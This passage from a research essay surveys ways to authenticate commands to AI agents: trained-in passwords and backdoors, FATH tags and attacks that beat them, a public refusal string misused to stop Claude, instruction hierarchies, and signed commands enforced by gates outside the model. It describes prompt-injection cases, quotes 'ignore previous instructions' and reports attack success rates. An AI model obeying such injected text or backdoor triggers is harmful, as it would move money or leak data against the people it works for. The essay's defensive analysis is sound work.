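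Ordinary further training did even more damage. When Li and Kim fine-tuned the medical model on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 71.5%. Their figures for precision (the share of the model's answers that it was right to give) and recall (the share of legitimate questions that it answered) show that the lock had almost stopped working. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that the test set had three questions the model should answer for every one it should refuse.

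Of every 400 test questions, the model should have answered 300 and refused 100. After the fine-tuning, recall was 90.35%, so it answered 271 of the 300, about as many as before. Precision was 76.13%, so it gave 271 / 0.7613 ≈ 356 answers in all. The other 85 answers were to questions it should have refused. Before the fine-tuning, it had answered fewer than one in 100 of those. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another general collection, did less harm. Accuracy fell to 86.0%, and by the same calculation the model answered about 35 of the 100 questions it should have refused. An owner who updates a model like this would have to test the key after every update and often train it in again.

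SafeTrigger survived further fine-tuning much better, partly because the company can add its 11 safety examples again each time. But the customer can train in a competing phrase without knowing the secret one. When Li and Kim added 11 harmful examples that began with their own random string, the share of harmful questions that the model answered rose from 5.5% to 18.8%. Across five combinations of training settings, the share ranged from 12.8% to 33.2%, so how well the competing phrase works depends on settings that have nothing to do with who is authorised. Prefilling raised the share to 94.6%, although SafeTrigger was never meant to stop jailbreaks.

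Li and Kim also evaluated a third method, Instructional Fingerprinting, which bears on whether a trained-in check requires an exact match. It trains a model to output its owner's mark in response to secret phrases, so that the owner can later prove where the model came from. This behavior survived both further fine-tuning and the removal of a fifth of the model's weights. But the model also produced the mark for all 16 wrong secrets that Li and Kim made in the same way as the real ones, even though its training had included eight near misses with a different response. It seems to have learned to respond to the sentence around the secret more than to the secret itself. Sixteen trials are few, but they are enough to show that the model doesn't work as a password check.

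Li and Kim consider the view that cryptography and ordinary system controls should authenticate commands instead. They accept that such controls can give stronger guarantees, and they don't propose replacing them. But they argue that people may still adopt trigger-based methods as a light extra layer, because these are cheaper, easier to deploy or more compatible with existing systems. They conclude that researchers should make the security claims testable and find the failures before deployment. This is a good reason to evaluate trained-in passwords, but it gives little support for relying on them.

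The argument from cost is strongest when the goal is to restrict access to knowledge. A model produces a medical answer directly from its weights, with no separate step where software could check a permission. Liu and colleagues considered running one model for professionals and another for the public, but rejected the idea because two models would be a burden to train and maintain. An agent's actions are different, because a payment has to pass through ordinary software before any money moves. A company can check there whether the manager approved the payment, at little extra cost.

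### Secret words and hashed tags

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) replaces a sensitive word in an authorised user's request with a secret one before the request reaches the model. For example, "delete" becomes "toeowx". Suo trained or instructed the model to turn "toeowx" into the command that deletes a file, and "delete" into an error code. An attacker's email that asks the agent to delete everything should then produce only errors.

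Suo's "signature" is a code word and involves no cryptography. It doesn't depend on the rest of the message, so anyone who learns it can use it to delete any file. No unsigned order succeeded in Suo's tests, but the simulated attackers didn't have the code word and had no chance to extract it from the agent. A prompted GPT-4 model followed all the signed orders, while a smaller fine-tuned model followed between 73% and 100% of them, depending on how they were phrased.

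Suo used a language model to make the substitution, because users can ask for a deletion in many ways, such as "I don't want to see this file anymore". If a user pastes a suspicious email into the request, that model might sign the attacker's instructions along with the user's.

FATH, short for Formatting Authentication with Hash-based Tags, uses new secrets for every request. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, designed it to stop prompt injection. Applied to the manager's order, it would work like this:

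1. The application uses HMAC to compute five new tags from data that changes with each request. In one example each tag is eight characters long, such as "e277e1c7".
2. It puts "pay invoice 17" between two copies of the first tag, and the text of the invoice between two copies of the second.
3. It tells the model to write its reasoning inside the third tag, its response to the manager inside the fourth, and its response to any other instruction inside the fifth. It also includes worked examples, some with an injected instruction and some without.
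4. The model writes its output, sorted into the tagged sections.
5. Ordinary code finds the fourth tag, keeps the text inside it and discards everything else.

FATH lets the model respond to an attacker's instructions but gives it a harmless place to put the response. Wang and colleagues chose this over telling the model to ignore extra instructions because an attacker can counter that rule by writing "ignore previous instructions", which leaves the model with two contradictory orders. FATH tries to avoid that conflict.

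The HMAC here only supplies labels that an outsider can't predict, with about a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing an eight-character tag. Unusually for an HMAC, nobody uses it to check the manager's order.

The code can check that a section has the right label, but not whether the text inside responds to the manager or the supplier. The model decides that, and its prompt contains the correct labels. An attacker therefore only needs to get the model to put the wrong text inside the fourth tag, and can do this without knowing the tag.

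An experiment by Wang and colleagues on GPT-3.5 shows how much FATH depends on the model's cooperation. Against attackers who knew how FATH worked, the full method blocked every attack. Without the hash-based tags, between 6% and 18% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of injected task. With the tags but without the instructions for sorting responses, between 34% and 56% succeeded, so the instructions contributed more to the defence than the tags did.

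On Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the same kind of informed attacker beat the complete system in 26% to 34% of cases, presumably because the weaker model was worse at following the sorting rules. FATH also made the answers worse when there was no attack. An AI judge scored answers out of 10, and FATH lowered the average score from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.31 to 6.73 on Llama 3.

### FATH on newer models

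In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) retested FATH on the AgentDojo benchmark in July 2026 to compare it with their own system, which checks signed instructions outside the model.

FATH cut attack success from 69.4% to 2.8% on DeepSeek-Chat, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 44.4% to 13.9%, and the agent completed fewer tasks under attack. GPT-5-Chat had the best result: attack success fell from 69.4% to zero, and the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 30.6% to 47.2%. All these percentages are consistent with a test of only 36 cases, in which one successful attack would be 2.8%, so small differences between them mean little.

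Weng and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically against FATH, and tested them on question-answering tasks and on tasks where the attacker wants the output to contain a particular link. Both attacks get the model to put injected content in the authorised section, even after it has identified the content as an injection.

The simpler attack succeeded on 33% of question-answering tasks with GPT-5-Chat and 22% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For links, it succeeded 5% of the time with GPT-5-Chat and 42% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The stronger attack reached 54% and 49% on the question-answering tasks. Neither attack required guessing a tag or breaking the hash function.

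Getting an answer to include false text is easier than getting an agent to transfer money, as in AgentDojo. Newer models may also resist these attacks better than GPT-5-Chat did. Still, the original test found no successful attacks on GPT-3.5 from people who knew the defence, but two new attacks succeeded about half the time on a stronger model. A low attack success rate for FATH is evidence only about the attacks tried so far, and using an HMAC does not make that evidence apply to new ones.

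### Permissions that travel with the prompt

*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) describes a design that resembles FATH but relies much less on the model. The user's device attaches to each prompt a block listing the current permissions, which might depend on whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes. The model proposes actions as usual, and the server checks that the permissions allow each one before it runs. If they don't, the server refuses or asks the user for further proof.

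In Chan's example, a user asks for a sandwich recipe from a website that also contains an instruction to email the user's password to an attacker. The permissions allow the agent to read the website, and the injected text makes the model call the email tool, but the server blocks the call. The server would also block the call if a hidden trigger had caused it, because the decision doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

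Chan reports no experiments, and the cryptography needs improvement. The design sends a public key with the permissions, and the server checks that it matches a private key for those permissions. If the public keys really are public, an attacker could replace a low permission level with a high one and attach the matching key. It would be safer for the device to sign the permissions with a private key and for the server to verify the signature.

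Chan also acknowledges that the server can't stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. If the manager's prompt permits transfers, an injected instruction on invoice 17 could still cause a transfer to the supplier's second account.

The table shows how the five designs divide the work.

| Design | What ordinary code does | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | At most, inserts the key after a login | Recognise the key and the protected subject, and refuse without the key |
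| SafeTrigger | Adds the secret phrase to every request | Refuse harmful requests when the phrase is present, whatever else it has learned |
| Signed-Prompt | Carries out the genuine command and rejects the error code | Produce the genuine command only for the secret word |
| FATH | Makes the tags and extracts one section | Put only the response to the user in that section |
| Encrypted Prompt | Checks the permissions before each action | Nothing, as far as the permission check is concerned |

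### A stop signal that anyone could send

Anthropic published a string for testing its Claude models that caused trouble because it worked for everyone. Applications that use Claude must handle responses that break off when a safety classifier intervenes. Triggering this with a harmful request would be awkward and unreliable, so Anthropic documented the string, which always produced a refusal. It had a readable label followed by 64 hexadecimal characters, as many as in an HMAC based on SHA-256.

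Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string worked anywhere in the input, whether in a user's message, a wiki page that the application had retrieved, the output of a tool or another person's message in a shared chat. If the application stored the conversation and sent it again with each request, Claude refused every later request too, until someone removed the string.

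A supplier could have stopped all the accounts agent's work by printing the string on an invoice. Frichette gives malware as one example of where the string has been used, presumably to stop analysts from examining the malware with Claude. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer causes a refusal.

Accepting a stop signal from anybody can be unsafe, even if the signal can only prevent an action, because the agent it stops may be running a check. Frichette warns that a customer could use the string to halt an automated compliance check on their own account.

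Frichette recommended filtering the string out of user input, retrieved documents and tool outputs. That is much easier than filtering out an unknown trigger, because the exact string is known. However, developers can no longer run the test if their test messages pass through the same filter, just as a filter for hidden triggers also removes genuine credentials. Keeping the string secret would have helped only until it leaked from test code or logs.

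A better solution is to send the signal outside the text. The developer's software could request a test refusal through a setting in the API call, which no document or chat message can change. The same characters on an invoice would then have no effect.

The string may never have been a backdoor in Claude's weights, since the refusals it imitated come from classifiers that monitor the response. The lesson still applies to trained-in passwords, because a model that has learned to react to a phrase in the system prompt may also react to it in an email. Training can teach the model to consider where the phrase appears, but the model then relies on role markers, which it can misjudge.

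### A master password against unknown ones

Forethought's research note also suggests using an approved backdoor against hidden ones. Developers would train in a "master password" that overrides any passwords they don't know about. The idea is untested, but if it worked, developers wouldn't have to find the hidden password first, which is often the hardest part.

The SafeTrigger experiments are somewhat encouraging. Eleven examples with a secret phrase restored most of the refusals in a model that 100 harmful examples had corrupted. But that corruption was always active, so the training could counter it directly. A hidden password has no visible effect until someone uses it, and the master password would then have to override it even though the developers had never seen the two conflict.

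Li and Kim's experiment with a competing phrase comes closest to testing that contest, and the result is discouraging. The attacker's phrase weakened the protection even though each side had only 11 examples with its own phrase. Li and Kim attribute this to statistical dominance, meaning that the model follows whichever association its training made stronger, regardless of which phrase is called the master.

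Developers could try to train the model to put the master password above any hidden one. They might plant many passwords of their own, teach the model that the master password overrides each of them, and hope that this carries over to passwords they haven't seen. An insider who knew the master password could prepare for this by adding training examples in which the hidden password overrides it. A secret loyalty that needs no password would be even harder to counter, because the developers would have no examples of the trigger to imitate.

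The harm a thief could do with a stolen master password also depends on what the password does. If it only restores the model's normal safeguards, the thief gains little beyond the ability to make the agent refuse things. If it makes the model obey whoever supplies it, the developers have built the kind of password that Forethought warns about.

Only the version that restores safeguards seems worth testing. One team could hide a password in each of several models, and a second team could train a master password into the same models without knowing the hidden ones. The researchers would put a model's hidden password and the master password in the same prompt and count how often the hidden behaviour still appears. They should repeat the count after ordinary fine-tuning, which caused most of the damage to SudoLM.

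## Ranking instructions by who gave them

The companies that build the leading models publish a ranking of everyone who can give a model instructions, and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. This method doesn't rely on a secret phrase, so there is no secret for an attacker to steal. But it protects an agent only if each piece of text reaches the model with the right rank and the model acts on that rank.

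### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and publishes it in the Model Spec, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition sets out five levels of authority and a category of text with no authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
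| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | Root and system |
| User | The person using the application | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | They don't count as instructions unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

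OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

In OpenAI's terms, the accounts agent's system prompt is a developer message, because the company that built the application wrote it. "Pay approved suppliers only" therefore outranks the manager's "pay invoice 17", and the agent should refuse if the supplier isn't approved. The small print on the invoice comes from a tool, so it has no authority, and the agent should treat its request for a second payment only as information about the invoice.

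When two messages have the same rank, the model follows the later one. This lets a manager change their mind, but it also lets anyone who can add text at the user level cancel the manager's earlier orders. No lower-level text, whether a command, a moral appeal or a clever argument, should affect how the model interprets a higher-level rule.

The bottom row of the table has an exception. If the manager writes "follow the payment steps in the supplier handbook", the handbook gains authority that it would otherwise lack. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a clarification from October 2025: a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Agents would be tiresome to use without this exception, since people often ask them to work from documents that contain instructions. But whether the model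 follows those instructions then depends on how it interprets the user's intentions, and an attacker can write a document to suit those intentions.

### Anthropic's version

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Anthropic gets the most trust and users usually get the least, but the order isn't strict. Operators can't direct Claude against the basic interests of the users it is serving, and Claude should refuse seriously unethical requests even from Anthropic.

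Emails, search results and tool outputs aren't principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not obey them. This is close to OpenAI's "no authority" category.

*Understanding Principals*, an online copy of the relevant chapter of the constitution, defines Anthropic's decisions as those made through the company's official processes for legitimate decision-making. An executive who bypasses those processes therefore doesn't have Anthropic's authority, at least on paper. This rule addresses the bad-faith signer more directly than a signature check does, but Claude usually can't tell from a message which process produced it.

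### Claims of authority and relayed approvals

Anyone can type "this is Anthropic's safety team" into a chat window, so under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It should also examine requests to relax its limits more closely than requests to be careful, because it would usually agree to be more careful for any user. This is sensible for most requests, but the published test string that made Claude refuse shows that an outsider can also do harm with a request for caution.

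In one case in OpenAI's Spec, a high-ranking system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse a request that breaks a root rule, because no message can change the root level. For root rules, the model therefore doesn't have to work out whether the claim is true.

Approvals that pass through another agent are harder to authenticate. Suppose the company also has a purchasing agent, which sends the accounts agent the message "the manager has approved invoice 17". The purchasing agent might be right, might have misunderstood the manager, or might have read the approval in a supplier's email. Under the constitution, if the relaying agent lacks the authority to give an approval itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action, not as the approval. Relaying approvals doesn't give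 an agent the power to approve payments. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority.

For the accounts agent, the other information might be an entry in the company's approval system. If there is no entry, the agent should ask the manager. A model that follows this rule perfectly may still be unable to tell whether the approval was real, so some designers want approvals to carry cryptographic proof from one agent to the next.

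OpenAI's Spec addresses the same problem with a "scope of autonomy", an agreed limit on what the agent may do. The scope can list allowed tools, a maximum cost and a time limit, and it must include a point where the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agent must work within the same scope, and only the original user or developer can widen it. The 2026 revision adds that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, as Mowshowitz notes. So if the accounts agent may not pay more than €5,000, it shouldn't ask the purchasing agent to make a larger payment either.

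Ranking instructions by source can still fail when one agent writes another agent's prompt. Under the constitution, a Claude model that directs sub-agents acts as their operator or user, while their replies to it count only as information. This division is reasonable, but if the directing agent has followed an injected instruction, its orders to the sub-agents still carry a principal's rank, and the sub-agents would be applying the ranking correctly if they obeyed.

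### How the rank gets to the model

The simplest way to convey rank is to put role markers around each message. OpenAI's Spec states that the application, not the model, always sets a message's role. The markers are reserved tokens, with numbers in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text should never produce. If a supplier types a marker's characters into an invoice, a properly built application encodes them as several ordinary tokens, which spell out the marker without producing the reserved token.

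This protection works only against people who don't control the application. A developer can send OpenAI's models any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. Someone who runs an open-weight model can construct the token sequence directly. In both cases the marker records where the application put the text, so it is useful only if that placement is correct.

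Training then has to give the markers their meaning. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described an early method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). When instructions of different ranks are compatible, the model learns to follow them all. When they conflict, it learns to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. If h is the higher-ranked instruction, ℓ the conflicting lower-ranked one and f the model's distribution over responses, the aim is

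f(· | h, ℓ) ≈ f(· | h)

for the conflicts in the training examples, and developers hope that this carries over to new ones.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two ranks, instructions and data. A front end puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted data in separate sections, marks them with reserved tokens, and removes any imitation of those tokens from the data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples in which some of the data contained injected instructions and the correct response ignored them. The defence worked well against hand-written attacks, but less well against attacks automatically optimised against the model.

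A marker at the start of a long invoice may be thousands of tokens away from the sentence that matters. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks every token instead. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE takes the numbers for a data token in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The embedding keeps its length but is now at right angles to the embedding of the same word in an instruction, since a(−b) + ba = 0. So "pay" in the invoice and "pay" in the manager's order are different inputs from the first layer on. Zverev and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with this change were better at separating instructions from data and resisting injections, even without special training against attacks.

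In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a handful of new embeddings to the start of the input and optimised them to make the model ignore instructions in the data, without changing the model's weights. The embeddings don't correspond to any word, so nobody can type them. A developer can leave them out when the agent handles no untrusted text.

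Defensive tokens resemble SafeTrigger's secret phrase because both are special inputs at the start that change how the model behaves. Unlike the phrase, defensive tokens have no written form that could leak into a log or a document. But neither defensive tokens nor ASIDE's rotation identifies who is giving an order, so the model can't use them to distinguish the manager from an intern who types into the same box.

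### The rank that the software assigns and the rank that the model infers

When an application puts an invoice in a tool message, it ranks the invoice by a fixed rule. The model then internally estimates who is speaking, and may rely on the invoice's wording as well as the message's role marker. Most prompt injection exploits the difference between the assigned rank and the model's estimate.

Ye and colleagues measured that estimate with role probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. In normal conversations, the marker and the style always go together. User messages have user markers and also sound like questions, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either one. To avoid this, the researchers made five copies of each passage of ordinary web text, put a different role marker around each copy, and trained the probes to tell the copies apart. Because the copies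 differed only in their markers, the probes could learn nothing about style.

Ye and colleagues used these probes to show that a text's style outweighs the marker. The text's position also had an effect, as did a plain declaration such as "The following is user text". The injected text then gets the privileges of the role it imitates. This failure differs from disobedience because a model that mistakes the invoice's text for the manager's instructions may still be following the chain of command faithfully.

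An application can cause text to be ranked wrongly before the model reads it. In OpenAI's Spec, the user role covers input from end users and is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If a developer pastes the supplier's invoice into the same user message as the manager's order, both have the user marker, and even a model that reads markers perfectly will give the invoice the same rank as the order. Developers can avoid this by keeping untrusted text in a tool message or labelling it as untrusted.

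Users can cause the same problem. In one of the Spec's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for help with an email about it. The last line of the article asks the assistant to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The user didn't put the article in quotation marks, and no software has marked where the user's words end. The model should help with the email and ask whether the user meant the last line. To do this, it has to infer from the wording who wrote that line, and attackers exploit this kind of inference elsewhere.

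### What models do when instructions conflict

A model that follows the system message 70% of the time in a conflict may seem to respect rank, but it may simply find the system message's instruction easier or more natural. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a test that separates the two explanations. It uses 41 pairs of opposing instructions about matters such as language, format, tone and word choice, and presents them in four ways:

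- The instruction is in the system message, and the user message contains only the task.
- The instruction is in the user message, with no system message.
- The system message contains one instruction and the user message the opposite.
- Both instructions are in the user message.

The first two arrangements show whether the model can follow each instruction when nothing conflicts with it. The fourth shows which instruction it follows more often when rank is not a factor. If the model follows the system's instruction more often in the third arrangement than the fourth would predict, the system message's rank is affecting which instruction it follows.

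The system message had such authority in only three of the eight models tested. On a 0-to-1 compliance scale, the effect was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b and +0.19 for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Two models showed no effect. The effect was negative for the other three, at −0.29 and −0.26 for two Llama models and −0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B. If a company uses one of those last three models, moving a rule from the user message to the system message might make the model less likely to follow it.

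A user message written in the style of a jailbreak reduced compliance with the system message almost to zero on the two Llama models. The models that did respect rank had no comparable drop. This is some evidence that training a model to respect rank also makes it more resistant to such messages, though the models may differ in many other ways. All the named models are open ones that a company can run itself, and several are small, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models behave. The conflicts were also mostly harmless, and a model that answers in French when the system message asks for German may still refuse to move money.

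Agents also face conflicts between the user and a tool. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests these in simulated environments where the agent takes several steps, and it also tests conflicts between the developer and the user. Results for state-of-the-art models varied between models and between the two kinds of conflict. A company choosing a model for an accounts agent should therefore check how often it sides with the user against a document, since a good score for siding with the developer against the user is weak evidence of this.

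The language of the instructions matters too. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark with 78,894 test cases in six languages. It measures how much a model's performance drops when a contradictory lower-ranked instruction is added to a higher-ranked one. The languages of the two instructions vary while the task and the conflict stay the same. A company that tests its agent only in English could miss a weakness to instructions in other languages, which a supplier could put in the small print.

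When OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, which includes this ranking, it said that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### Would better training be enough?

These failures may be temporary, since models have improved quickly at almost everything else. A model that always recognised the source of a text and always deferred to the higher rank would defeat most prompt injection. Outsiders have no rank, so their attacks depend on the model's mistakes and get harder as deference improves. The positive results for Gemma and gpt-oss suggest that models can learn at least part of this behaviour.

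Even against outsiders, though, an improvement in the average may not be enough. Suppose training leaves an agent obeying only one injected order in 1,000. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts still succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can resend a text that works and can use a private copy of the model to find one before sending anything.

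Perfect deference would also fail to stop the thief, because a rank belongs to a place in the conversation and not to a person. Anyone who sits down at the manager's unlocked laptop has the user's rank, and in a shared chat the manager and the intern may both have it. OpenAI acknowledges a more basic version of this problem. When a developer uses its models through the API, the model can't determine whether there is a user separate from the developer. An application can add "this message is from the finance manager" to the developer message, but the application has to verify that itself with a login or a signature, and the model only relays the result.

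The model's precautions have the same weakness. When an instruction's origin is unclear, the model should ask the user to confirm before it does anything consequential, but if a thief is using the manager's account, the thief will be the one who answers. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Anyone with access to the account could therefore waive the precaution, though the revision may change little in practice because users could already widen what the agent may do.

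A backdoor is an even more serious problem for the argument. Training on the hierarchy makes f(· | h, ℓ) close to f(· | h) for the conflicting instructions that the developers thought to include. A tamperer's trigger t isn't among them, so the training doesn't require f(· | h, t) to be close to f(· | h). The model could follow the hierarchy in every benchmark and still obey the trigger, since the benchmarks don't contain it either. Hierarchy training might weaken an existing backdoor, as further training weakened SudoLM's lock, but Li and Kim found that another trained-in behaviour survived further training.

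Many triggers also aren't instructions, so the ranking doesn't apply to them. A model can correctly treat a drug name in a tool result as having no authority and still react to it. ASIDE has the same limit. Its rotation marks the drug name as data, but the model still has to read data, and someone who poisons its training can teach it to react to the rotated version of the word.

### When judgement catches what a signature would miss

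Defenders of the model's own judgement can reply that an ordinary signature check accepts any order with a valid signature, however strange, whereas a model can notice when an order makes no sense.

In an example from OpenAI's Spec, a user asks the agent to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. The page contains normal advice, but an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give administrator access to outside accounts. The request comes from a genuine user with the authority to make it, so if the user had signed it, the signature would be valid. The agent should still stop, point out that the directions contradict normal security practice, and ask for confirmation.

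The same kind of judgement could help when a key is stolen or a signer acts in bad faith. An accounts agent might question an order to send €400,000 to a supplier the company has never used, even if the manager's credentials are valid. Under the constitution, Claude should go further and refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* likewise says that the 2026 revision aims for good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

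But the wiki example is an easy one, since hardly any IT department would ask staff to give outsiders administrator access. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism of many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec, arguing that several considerations all point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A fraudster would more likely send a polite notice that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. Suppliers do change banks, so even a careful reader may find no reason in the text to doubt the notice. The agent needs a fact from outside the message, such as the account number in the company's own records.

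A model's judgement is also least reliable when the model has a backdoor, because the trigger can change that judgement. A second model could review the order, but it would need to come from a different source, or the same trigger might work on both.

These limits are less serious if the model's judgement can block an order but never approve one. The accounts agent could then object to a payment that the manager had properly authorised, but couldn't decide on its own to make one that nobody had authorised. An attacker who fooled the model would avoid an objection but still need a valid authorisation. Some legitimate payments would be delayed, so the company needs a way to overrule mistaken objections through a channel separate from the chat window.

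## Signed commands checked outside the model

If a manager signs an order and a gate between the model and its tools enforces it, the company does not have to rely on the model's reading of the order. The model still reads the invoice and proposes the payment, but the gate compares the proposal with the signed order and blocks anything that doesn't match. Persuasive small print in the invoice can then alter the proposal without changing what the company pays.

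Several research groups described such gates in 2026, and Google has published a payment protocol based on a similar idea. Nobody has broken the cryptography in these designs. The attacks that still work mostly exploit commands that are too loosely specified.

### From the manager's order to the payment

Suppose the manager wants the accounts agent to pay invoice 17, for €1,500, to the supplier's usual account. The full procedure has seven steps:

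1. The manager's software writes the order as a structured record, using rules that give each order exactly one string of bytes.
2. It adds the recipient (the agent that may act on the order), the scope (the action, invoice, amount and account), an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The manager checks the record on screen and signs it with a private key that the agent can't use.
4. The gate verifies the signature, recipient and expiry time, and marks the nonce as used.
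5. The gate releases only the permitted fields to the model as the order.
6. When the model proposes a tool call, the gate compares it with those fields and runs it only if it matches.
7. The gate logs the order, the proposal and its own decision.

Each step prevents a particular failure. If the software skipped the first and joined the fields together, invoice 17 for €1,500 and invoice 171 for €500 would both become "171500", and a signature on one order would be valid for the other. The gate could also reject a genuine order, because two programs may write the same record in JSON, a common text format, with different spacing or with the fields in a different sequence. For payments under Google's protocol, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a standard that gives each record a single written form. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a gate for robots,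 also puts a fixed label in front of the record before hashing it, so that nobody can use a signature made for another purpose to authorize an order.

Unless it names its recipient, an order the manager signed for a test copy of the agent would also work on the live one. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a small service robot and an industrial arm that both recognize the command to move an object. The gate has to compare the named recipient with an identity it stores itself, because an attacker can change a name that arrives over the network.

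Without a scope, the signature shows that the manager wrote "pay invoice 17", but the model still has to find the amount and the account in the supplier's document. An order the manager signed in March and forgot would still be valid in December if it had no expiry time.

If orders are unsigned, anyone who can get a record to the gate can order a payment. Signing with a key that the agent can use is not much better, because a hijacked agent could sign its own orders. If the model, rather than the gate, verifies the signature, an attacker can try to manipulate the model into ignoring the result, as with FATH's tags. The gate must also block everything when it fails. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against a controller that runs the model's raw output when the gate crashes.

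Releasing only the permitted fields stops an attacker from passing off added text as part of a genuine message. Someone could write "and settle the overdue balance" below the signed order, and the signature on the original part would still verify. If the software then passed on the whole message as the manager's, the added line would carry the manager's authority.

The gate protects the money by comparing each tool call with the manager's signed order. If it verified only the order itself, the supplier's small print could still change the account number before the agent made the payment.

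The log lets the company find out later whether the manager, the model or the gate was at fault. To make changes visible, the gate can include the hash of each entry in the next:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Changing an old entry then changes every later value. But an attacker who replaces the whole log can compute a new, consistent chain, so the company should regularly store the latest value somewhere else.

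### Replay

The nonce is there to stop replay attacks, in which someone resends a copy of a signed order. The gate has to look up the nonce and mark it as used in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both pass the check before the gate records either.

Replays can happen without an attacker, because an agent that gets no answer may send its request again. The gate should therefore mark the nonce as used before it makes the payment. If the bank's system then fails, the order can't be reused, and someone has to find out whether the money moved before the manager signs a new one. Marking the nonce after the payment would avoid this, but a crash between the two steps could lead to a second payment.

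Remembering nonces isn't enough if an order isn't tied to a specific purchase, because an attacker who intercepts an unused payment order could attach it to a different purchase and present it first. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined both this attack and the reuse of orders in Google's protocol. The system needed to bind each order to its context and also allow it only once, because these measures solved different problems. The memory required depends on how many orders are in progress at once, not on how many there have ever been.

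Restoring the gate from a backup can undo its protection against replay. If the company restores last night's copy, the gate loses its record of this morning's nonces, and this morning's orders work again until they expire. Chepuri and Srivastava's proof that their gate resists replay assumes that its records never roll back. To guard against rollback, they suggest a counter that can only go up or a checkpoint on another trusted machine.

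### One signature for a chain of steps

Many office tasks involve several actions. If the manager signed each action separately, an attacker could omit one or change the order. Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), which Weng and colleagues compared with FATH, uses one signature for the whole sequence.

Their main example is a quarterly financial report. A control agent runs the process, and a data agent fetches records and writes the draft. A member of staff signs six blocks in advance:

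- B₁ contains the whole instruction in words and triggers no action.
- B₂ hands the retrieval and drafting to the data agent.
- B₃ retrieves the general ledger, payroll and tax records for the first quarter of 2026.
- B₄ sends the draft to a finance reviewer and pauses.
- B₅ retrieves the final report once a person has approved it.
- B₆ submits that report to stakeholders A and B.

Each block i has a template Tᵢ, which names the tool, fixes some arguments and limits the others. The signer's software builds the chain from the end:

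B′₆ = canon(T₆) ‖ 0

B′ᵢ = canon(Tᵢ) ‖ H(B′ᵢ₊₁), for i = 5, 4, 3, 2, 1

σ = Sign(sk, H(B′₁) ‖ 6)

Here canon produces the fixed byte form of a template, 0 is a string of zeros as long as a hash, and 6 is the number of blocks. Each block contains the hash of the next, so the hash of the first block depends on all six. The signature σ therefore fixes their content, order and number.

When the process starts, the gate verifies σ and stores H(B′₁) as the next expected hash. It hashes each block and compares the result with the expected hash. If they match, the gate releases the template, and from B₂ on the model proposes a tool call. The gate runs the call only if it fits the template. It then takes the next expected hash from the block just finished. The model never receives a later step before the current one is complete.

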